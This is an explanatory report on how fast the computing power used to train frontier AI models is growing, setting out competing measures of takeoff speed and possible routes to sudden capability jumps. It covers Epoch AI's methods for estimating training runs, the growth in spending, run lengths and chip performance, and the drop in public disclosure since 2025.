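# AI training compute and hard takeoff: how fast compute is growing and whether it could produce sudden jumps in capability

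## What is a hard takeoff, and why does computing power bear on it?

In AI, a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. A hard takeoff lasts days or months, while a soft takeoff lasts years or decades. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more intelligent one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers still disagree about how long this process would take, and much of the disagreement is about how much computing power developers have and what a sudden increase would let them do.

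The speed of a takeoff matters because institutions keep to fixed schedules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems of very rapid technological change, gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may be why its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. A week-long takeoff would be over before that notice period ended, while one lasting thirty years would leave time to pass laws and repeal bad ones.

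### How to clock a takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known scale for takeoff speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measures the time between a machine reaching human level and a machine becoming radically superintelligent. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. "Hard takeoff" is a looser term. *AI takeoff*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, applies it to anything from minutes to months, which includes some takeoffs Bostrom would call moderate, such as one lasting six months.

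Bostrom's scale is difficult to use because people do not agree on what would count as human level. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to look at the world economy instead. He defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year means growth of 100 percent. At 3 percent a year, doubling takes 23 years, so either event would be extraordinary. If the four-year doubling comes first, the world gets several years of plainly abnormal growth as a warning.

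In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, checked whether the economy has ever failed this test. It searched estimates of world output going back to prehistory for any doubling that happened without an earlier one at least a quarter as fast, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when agriculture began. The Industrial Revolution did not qualify, so it was slow by Christiano's standard. The data are thin, though, and the older case rests on very sparse records. AI Impacts also noted in May 2020 that the spreadsheet used for the check was temporarily wrong.

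A more serious difficulty is that gradual progress in AI can still count as fast on this test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this point by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. As an invented example, suppose AI initially accounts for 1 percent of world output and its output quadruples every year, while everything else stands still. Starting from 100, total output goes to 103, 115, 163 and then 355. It more than doubles in the fourth year, after rising only 63 percent over the first three. No four-year doubling came first, so this is not a slow takeoff, even though the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.

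Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the hard-takeoff view, objects to output as a measure for a different reason. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about Christiano's proposal, he expects world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, because regulation and other delays would keep weaker AI systems from having much economic effect. Christiano thinks that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI and will already have changed the economy greatly. Growth figures could leave this disagreement unresolved for years.

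Davidson (2023) offers another measure of takeoff in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a study for the grant-maker then named Open Philanthropy. He counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the change within a year if they gave it priority. This period ends about where Bostrom's begins. Davidson chose it because he thinks there is more disagreement about how long AI will take to reach human level once it is already hugely consequential. His median simulation put that period at about three years, and his best guess for the next one, from human level to superintelligence, was under a year. The same forecast can therefore describe a takeoff of years by Davidson's measure and of months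 by Bostrom's, so a quoted takeoff time is ambiguous unless its starting point is given.

The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how quickly AI improves from how quickly its effect on the world grows. These measures of takeoff speed tend to mix the two. Bostrom's scale is about improvement, while Christiano's is about effect. Trends in computing hardware bear most directly on improvement.

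### Speed and discontinuity

Progress can be fast without being discontinuous, though people often use the two words as if they meant the same thing. A discontinuity is a single step worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures its size by that number of years (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work a human can). In 2007, for example, the rating of the best chess programs rose in one step by a little over five years' worth of progress.

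Jumps worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seem to be rare in technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, still being updated in 2020) lists ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one interesting metric, and 53 that were smaller or less clear. These cases show that very large jumps happen, but they can't show how likely one is in a particular technology, because nobody has counted all the technologies and metrics in which no jump occurred.

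Progress can be very fast without a sudden jump. An ability that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year, with no jump along the way. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on Davidson's study, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. AI Impacts points out that the feedback loop of AI improving itself is not strictly a discontinuity either, since each step is only a little faster than the one before, although it could look much like one to people.

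The terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff add to the confusion. In a "slow" takeoff, weaker AI systems already speed up research, while in a "fast" one little happens until a sudden leap. On one way of drawing the curves, AI is therefore further ahead at every date in the slow takeoff. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends saying smooth or sharp, or else soft or hard. Yudkowsky rejects this way of drawing the curves. In his version, the slow curve starts to rise shortly before the fast one peaks, and it reaches the top later.

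Yudkowsky argues that even if computing power grows perfectly smoothly, the effects of AI don't have to. He gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago. An almost critical pile of uranium existed before the critical one, but only about an hour before. The Wright brothers built prototypes too, but none of them was a working plane that was merely 80 percent slower. I think these examples show less than he wants them to.

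They show that smooth growth in an input does not guarantee smooth effects. Determining whether AI has a threshold like a reactor's requires separate evidence about how its ability responds to computing power.

### Compute and its units

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turn an input into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.3 is one FLOP, and adding 0.7 to the result is another. FLOP/s means FLOP per second and measures a chip's speed. The two differ like kilometres and kilometres per hour, and writers on AI confuse them often enough that it is worth checking which one a figure uses.

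An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do huge numbers of these operations at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are familiar examples.

Training is the process that sets the parameters. The developer runs examples through the model, compares each output with the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the error, over and over. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe the first and broadest stage as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into producing the model. If 10,000 chips each complete 10^14 useful operations a second for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, the total is

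10^4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Inference is running a trained model to produce output, such as a chatbot's plan for a trip. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took. That fraction has grown with reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues note that these systems need more compute per use as a result.

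Compute became the common measure of what goes into AI partly because it is easy to count. A FLOP is the same unit in a chess program and a language model, whereas nobody has a natural unit for the quality of a dataset or a research idea. Compute also has a good record, with Bengio and colleagues attributing the past decade's advances largely to bigger training runs. It can also be bought directly. Bostrom treats the growth of a machine's intelligence as the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to that effort. He suggests that recalcitrance may be low for hardware because a project could grow by orders of magnitude (factors of ten) just by buying more. Forecasts based on compute can miss other factors, however. Davidson's model doesn't treat training data separately, and a wholly new kind of AI that worked much better than today's neural networks could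 make such forecasts irrelevant.

Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from fewer operations, so counting FLOP alone understates progress. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If a new model uses 10 times the compute of an old one and its algorithms are 3 times as efficient, it has 30 times the effective compute. A developer using the old algorithms would have needed 30 times the old model's FLOP to match it. The new model isn't necessarily 30 times as capable, because capability may not rise in proportion to effective compute. The conversion also assumes that enough compute could always have made up for worse algorithms. Davidson explicitly assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI even with the methods of 2020.

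### Three routes from compute to a jump

A developer could carry out one training run far larger than any before it. If ability rises with training compute, a run a thousand times the size of the previous one might produce years' worth of progress in one step, which would be a discontinuity in the strict sense.

A great many copies of a new human-level system could also run on existing chips. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the machines that trained the system could then run many copies at once. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses that term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when the software is developed.

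Or AI could improve its own software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms would make AI systems better at research, and those systems would then find even better algorithms. If this loop makes progress accelerate, it is called a software intelligence explosion. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill say they think this type could be the most sudden, because training a new model takes about three months and building a new chip factory takes years.

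AI Impacts doubts all of these. If extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would presumably have bought it long before AI reached human level. Copying is not unique to AI either. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines overnight, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Feedback loops are also common, and very few run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. These are reasonable grounds for a low starting estimate, but each depends on a quantity that could be unusual for AI, such as how much hardware a developer could suddenly use or how much better a new system is than the one it replaces. The routes can also reinforce one another, since a software feedback loop would need a large stock of chips running copies of a capable AI researcher.

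## How fast is the compute behind frontier models growing?

Whether a training run counts as a leap depends on how fast training runs normally grow. The compute behind frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on November 5, 2026. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models and their training compute, bases this trend on models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. At 5 times a year, a run a thousand times the size of its predecessor would equal a little over four years of growth in one step.

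Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for growth in frontier training compute is 4 to 6 times a year. Over five years, 4 times a year compounds to about a 1,000-fold increase and 6 times a year to nearly 7,800-fold. A five-year forecast could therefore be off by a factor of two or three in either direction even if the trend holds.

### How outsiders estimate a run's compute

Few of the figures behind this trend come from developers. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out the two main ways of working out the rest.

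One is to count the operations. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more, which makes 6 in all. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens,

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

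Many newer models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so N has to be the number in use, not the total. Elon Musk said in April 2026 that his company xAI was training one model with 6 trillion parameters and another with 10 trillion, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网. To convert those numbers into FLOP, an outsider would still have to guess how many parameters each model uses per token and how many tokens the training takes.

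The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak throughput × utilisation × seconds.

Peak throughput is the highest FLOP/s a chip can reach on paper. Utilisation is the share of it that goes into the arithmetic the model needs, typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs. Suppose a developer trains on 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s when it works with 8-bit numbers. Together they have a peak of 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilisation for three months, or 7.9 million seconds, the total is

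4 × 10^20 × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10^6 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Outsiders guess that the biggest flagship models of early 2026 used about this much training compute. They base their guesses on how many chips the companies probably had, and no developer has confirmed the figures.

The amount of compute delivered depends heavily on the number format. An H100 is about half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, so the same chips would deliver only about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in that format. Epoch AI counts all operations equally, whatever the format, so a developer can double its apparent compute by switching to shorter numbers, without buying more chips. Some of the recent growth may come from such switches.

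Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually involves a guess about utilisation. When it has too little information for either method, it sometimes infers compute from test scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute it knows, fits a curve, and reads off the compute that would match the new model's scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, against a true figure of 1.0 × 10^24. The method can also overestimate compute for models with better algorithms, since those raise scores too. Epoch AI does not use it for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how much computation they do while answering.

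Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each estimate. "Confident" means a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, illustrates "confident" with the example of a developer stating in a technical paper that it used 30,000 H100s for 45 days. Epoch AI cites its GPT-4 estimate, for which it had only second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, as an example of "speculative".

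These are Epoch AI's estimates for some well-known models:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Reported chips and training time |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Hardware details and test scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Test scores |
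| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, chips and company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models |

The GPT-4.5 figure may well be too low. *GPT 4.5*, a web page, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several clusters. If he meant ten times GPT-4's raw compute, the run used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the estimate from test scores.

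### Earlier estimates

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found much faster growth, with the compute in the largest runs doubling every 3.4 months from 2012 onwards, or more than tenfold growth a year. Its data ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that used most of its compute to simulate games. Epoch AI later found that AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master distort the trend so much that it prefers to exclude them. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

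*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, estimated that training compute grew by a factor of about 4 per year from 2010 to 2022. That figure covers notable models in general, not just the largest. In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates and got a factor of 4.1 per year. A newer Epoch AI fit, also starting in 2010, gives 4.4.

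The 2024 analysis also found that training compute for models among the ten largest at their release grew by a factor of 5.3 a year between 2010 and 2024, but that the pace fell to about 4.2 after 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that experiments before then were small compared with what the available hardware allowed. Once researchers saw that bigger neural networks worked better, they could scale up quickly on existing chips. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, a run needed a large cluster of its own, and growth slowed. If this is right, unused hardware capacity has already allowed one spurt in training compute, which ended around 2018.

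Language models followed a similar pattern a little later. Compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from 2017 to 2024, but much of that growth was catching up from a low base. By mid-2020 the largest language models used as much compute as the largest AI systems of any kind, and from then on their compute grew by a factor of about 5 a year, with a wide interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

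If the compute used in the largest training run had grown fourfold a year from GPT-3 in May 2020, it would have reached 1 × 10^25 FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Fivefold growth would have brought it to 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25, which is between the two. By the spring of 2026, the same rates give roughly 1 × 10^27 and 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The outside guess of 1.3 × 10^27 is close to the lower figure, so if that guess is right and no other developer did a much bigger run, growth since GPT-3 has been closer to fourfold a year than fivefold.

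### Where the growth comes from

Most of the growth comes from spending. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grows by a factor of about 1.49. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the annual growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of that increase and better value from chips for about a quarter.

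The agreement owes a little to luck, because the price figure covers only the years since 2023 and the improvement was uneven. Value for money hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Spending can't keep growing 3.5 times a year for long. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 flagship, cost about $500 million. Five more years of growth at that rate would bring the cost of a single run to more than $260 billion. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly projects that if compute keeps growing 4.6 times a year, the largest training cluster will cost about $200 billion to build by 2030. It projects that spending growth will then slow to 20 percent a year because of limits on power and chips. In a more pessimistic scenario, where AI progress is disappointing, the largest cluster costs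 only $30 billion in 2030.

Developers can turn money into compute by using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI has estimated how much each contributed among frontier models since 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | about a third |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | about a quarter |

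These rates multiply to about 3.6, while training compute in the same dataset grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. Epoch AI attributes the difference to gaps in the data, since many models lack a figure for at least one factor. Better utilisation may have contributed a further factor of about 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had a utilisation estimate. Among the five largest models at any time, the number of chips matters more, accounting for nearly half of the growth.

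### The limit on run length

Longer training runs have been a cheap way to get more compute, because the developer doesn't need any more chips. There is a point, though, at which a longer run stops being worthwhile. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date. An earlier start gives more time for training, but it also commits the developer to older chips and older algorithms. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips offer 1.35 times as much performance per dollar, so waiting a year is worth a factor of 3 × 1.35 = 4.05. If the developer can't upgrade partway through, the value of a run lasting T years is proportional to

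T ÷ 4.05^T.

This is greatest when T = 1/ln 4.05 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI also gets 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months that reflects uncertainty about the rates.

Actual runs are getting closer to that length. Among 38 frontier language models since 2020, training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. At that pace, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, but the uncertainty interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029, so developers may have reached it already.

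If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, compute growth would slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6 (5 ÷ 1.4), and the doubling time would rise from 5.2 months to about 6.5. Over three years, compute would grow about 46-fold instead of 125-fold. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, spreading a run over several data centres or, as Epoch AI points out, adding new chips partway through a run. All of these cost money, whereas running for extra weeks on chips a company already owns mostly keeps it from using them for something else.

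By the same formula, the faster algorithms improve, the shorter the best training run becomes. If algorithms improved tenfold each year, the best length would fall to less than five months. Very rapid software progress during a hard takeoff would therefore give developers a reason to train smaller models more often, at least until they had more chips.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

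In 2025 the training compute of some leading companies' flagship models stopped growing. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released in February. Until then each new GPT had used more than the last, and about 100 times more from one whole-number version to the next.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how developers divide compute between two stages of training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Post-training is everything that comes after, such as practice on problems with checkable answers. Until late 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Tripling post-training compute helped at least as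 much as tripling pretraining compute, and it required much less additional compute because the starting amount was so small.

In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. The new techniques give about the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

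OpenAI could have used these techniques on a model as large as GPT-4.5 and had both advantages. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because this would have taken many more experiments and much more training data while Anthropic was ahead in coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He estimates that a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the size that would have continued the old pattern, would have needed 200,000 or more. He says that using around half of the company's GPUs for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

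This did not break the trend in the largest runs. In the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4.5, xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. But the largest models were not always the best. Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any earlier model and was not clearly better than GPT-5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than 3 times its compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have meant 56 times. So for a while, the best models improved a great deal with little growth in the compute used for their final training runs.

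OpenAI's total use of compute probably still rose. Its spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and much of that paid for experiments, which a count of FLOP in the final training run leaves out.

The reduction in total compute from relying on post-training was also temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Once the two are equal, tripling post-training compute roughly doubles the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You didn't expect another pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. If the outside guesses for early 2026 are right, his forecast was about a year too late.

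### The missing data since 2025

GPT-6 is now out, but people outside OpenAI have no official figure to check that forecast against. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) examines a timeline of leading models and finds none for which the developer had reported training compute. Almost every leading model of the past year lacks even a rough outside estimate. Companies have the figures, since regulators require them. Where outside estimates exist, they can be off by a factor of 30 or more (Bachler, 2026, *AI leaders say they want transparency*).

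AI companies have become more secretive in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scores them out of 100 for openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the things companies disclosed least. Some of the fall may be because the index added new questions and several companies that year.

The largest training run that Epoch AI had listed by mid-2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, hardly more than its estimate for Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. If the record had kept growing 5 times a year, it would have risen roughly tenfold between Grok 3's release and mid-2026. Either growth at the top stalled or companies did larger runs whose size outsiders could not estimate. The second seems more likely, given how much computing capacity the companies have added, but the public data are too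 incomplete to confirm this. The trend of 5 times a year is well supported up to mid-2025 and mostly extrapolation after that.

Training compute would still be growing quickly even if the newest estimates were far too high. If they were all three times too high, growth measured at 5 times a year over six years would actually be about 4.2 times a year. If they were ten times too high, it would be about 3.4. Either correction would change a forecast a lot, but compute would still be doubling in well under a year.

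Even with full disclosure, it would not always be clear what counts as a model's training compute. A developer may use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch AI points out that it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total.

Company spending offers a more recent, though indirect, check. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, in an entry from November 2026, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, which is fast enough to pay for continued growth in training runs. These totals also cover serving customers and running experiments, so they don't show how much went into any one model. The computing power of all AI chips sold worldwide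 is growing only about 2.5-fold a year, so a training run that grows fivefold each year must double its share of the world's new chips each year.

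## How fast are AI chips improving, and how much of their rated speed is usable?

Better chips let a developer do a larger training run without buying a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. For each quarter, it divides the total peak throughput of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars.

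That average combines improvement of about 6 percent a year before the switch to Blackwell chips with about 100 percent a year after it, so a forecast for a single year can be far off even if the average holds. The rate looks steadier over longer periods. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast, so it provides about 37 times as much performance per dollar. That is also an improvement of 49 percent a year over the nine years.

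### One chip, several ratings

Chips work faster with numbers stored in fewer bits, because shorter numbers need smaller circuits and the same wires can carry more of them each second. Halving the length usually at least doubles the speed. Shorter numbers also cause larger rounding errors, because a 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. Developers therefore usually keep the most sensitive steps of training in longer formats.

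SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100 at 989 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 with 8-bit numbers, or about 1 and 2 petaFLOP/s (1 petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s). Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high, which apply only when two of every four parameters are zero and the chip skips them. Developers rarely train large models that way. Sources can therefore list the H100 at 1, 2 or 4 petaFLOP/s, and a figure of 2 could mean either 8-bit arithmetic or 16-bit arithmetic with zeros skipped.

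An H100 training in 16-bit precision at 40 percent utilisation delivers about 0.4 petaFLOP/s, a tenth of its highest rating. Using the highest rating to estimate a training run's compute would overstate it by a factor of ten, which is how much frontier training compute grows in about 17 months.

Epoch AI partly corrects its price figures for precision by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits. An H100 therefore scores about 15,800 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers (989 × 16 or 1,979 × 8, counting in teraFLOP/s). The correction works less well for the GB300, which scores 40,000 with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers but 60,000 with 4-bit numbers, because Nvidia gave it extra 4-bit circuits.

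Earlier changes of number format brought even larger gains. An older study of AI chips, reposted by ALLPCB, estimated that 16-bit arithmetic on dedicated matrix circuits was roughly 10 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Chip designers have already halved the number of bits three times, from 32 to 4, and can halve it only twice more before reaching a single bit.

### Better manufacturing or shorter numbers?

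Nvidia's current generation, Rubin, is now in full production, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production*. The per-chip figures below combine SemiAnalysis' list with Rubin specifications from Wccftech and Tom's Hardware. Link speeds are totals for both directions.

| Chip | 16-bit petaFLOP/s | 4-bit petaFLOP/s | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
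| H100 (2022) | 1.0 | no 4-bit mode | 3.35 | 0.9 |
| GB200 (2024) | 2.5 | 10 | 8 | 1.8 |
| GB300 (2025) | 2.5 | 15 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4 | 35 in training, 50 in inference | 22 | 3.6 |

Nvidia advertises Rubin as 5 times as fast as the GB200 in inference and 3.5 times as fast in training, but both comparisons use 4-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast. The GB300 is rated 50 percent faster than the GB200 with 4-bit numbers but is no faster with 16-bit numbers.

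From the H100 to Rubin, the highest rated training speed without skipping zeros rose nearly 18-fold, from about 2 petaFLOP/s to 35. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the rated speed rose 4-fold, or about 42 percent a year over four years. The remaining factor of about 4.4 comes from moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers and giving more of the chip to 4-bit arithmetic.

Nearly all of the fourfold gain comes from having more transistors. An H100 has 80 billion on one piece of silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that Rubin has 336 billion on two pieces, each close to the largest size that chipmakers can print. That is 4.2 times as many in total but only 2.1 times as many per piece. Denser manufacturing therefore doubled the speed in four years, and joining two pieces into one product doubled it again. The second doubling uses twice as much silicon,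 which is one reason chip prices have gone up.

Google's current training chip, the TPU 8t, has a 4-bit rating of 12.6 petaFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 6.5 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware. Rubin has roughly three times as much of both. Google makes up for this by connecting 9,600 chips in one group, or pod, with a combined rating of 121 exaFLOP/s (1 exaFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s). The previous generation, Ironwood, reached 42.5 exaFLOP/s with 9,216 chips, according to i-SCOOP. Much of that gain, too, probably comes from a change of format, because Google's rating for Ironwood was for 8-bit numbers.

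Epoch AI estimates that a dollar Google spent on its TPU v6e in late 2025 bought 5.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100, while a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought 2.3 times as much as one spent on the H100. The comparison favours Google because it pays its manufacturing partners' price for chips it designed itself, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin.

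### Memory, links and energy

Memory bandwidth is how quickly a chip can move data to and from its main memory. It rose 6.6-fold from the H100 to Rubin, or about 60 percent a year, faster than 16-bit speed but slower than the 4-bit ratings. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts growth in total memory bandwidth across all chips at 4.1 times a year and in total arithmetic capacity at 3.4 times. But the newer TPU 8t has 11.5 percent less bandwidth than Ironwood, apparently because Google chose an older type of memory to save money and avoid production problems.

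The links between neighbouring Nvidia chips have doubled in speed with each generation. Nvidia has also increased the number of chips they connect, from 8 in an H100 server to 72 in a GB200 or GB300 rack, which can matter as much as a faster chip. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) tested nearly identical Blackwell chips in 8-chip servers and 72-chip racks. When each user received 60 tokens a second, a chip in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as one in the server. At 130 tokens a second the advantage nearly disappeared, because each machine was serving so few users that 8 chips were enough.

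Energy efficiency has improved more slowly than value for money. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year from 2019 to 2025 while their power use doubled each year, so computation per watt rose about 25 percent a year. OpenAI's figures imply a slightly faster gain of about a third a year. According to Epoch AI, the power use of OpenAI's data centres tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year. At these rates, efficiency doubles every two and a half to three years.

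Tests of finished systems show much larger gains. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. One megawatt of GB300s ran 61,400 agents at once, compared with 2,600 for the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. NVIDIA claims an advantage of up to 15 times per megawatt on another agent benchmark. These are a vendor's results on workloads that suit its newest product, but careful selection alone can't explain such a large gap between the results and the chips' ratings. The H200 also makes very poor use of its rated speed on this kind of work.

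### Where the speed goes in training

Engineers call the utilisation of a training run its model FLOP utilisation, or MFU:

MFU = (6 × N × tokens processed per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak throughput).

As before, N is the number of parameters used for each token. An MFU of 100 percent would mean that every circuit did necessary work all the time.

Memory traffic is the first obstacle. A chip can't multiply numbers faster than they arrive, and the roofline model turns this into a formula, which Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* explains:

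attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak throughput and (memory bandwidth × operational intensity).

The roofline model plots a program's attainable speed against its operational intensity, which is the number of FLOP it does for each byte it fetches from memory. Speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat, and this roof-like shape gives the model its name. The corner, called the ridge point, is at an intensity equal to peak throughput divided by memory bandwidth. For an H100 using 16-bit numbers, that is 989 TFLOP/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 295 FLOP per byte.

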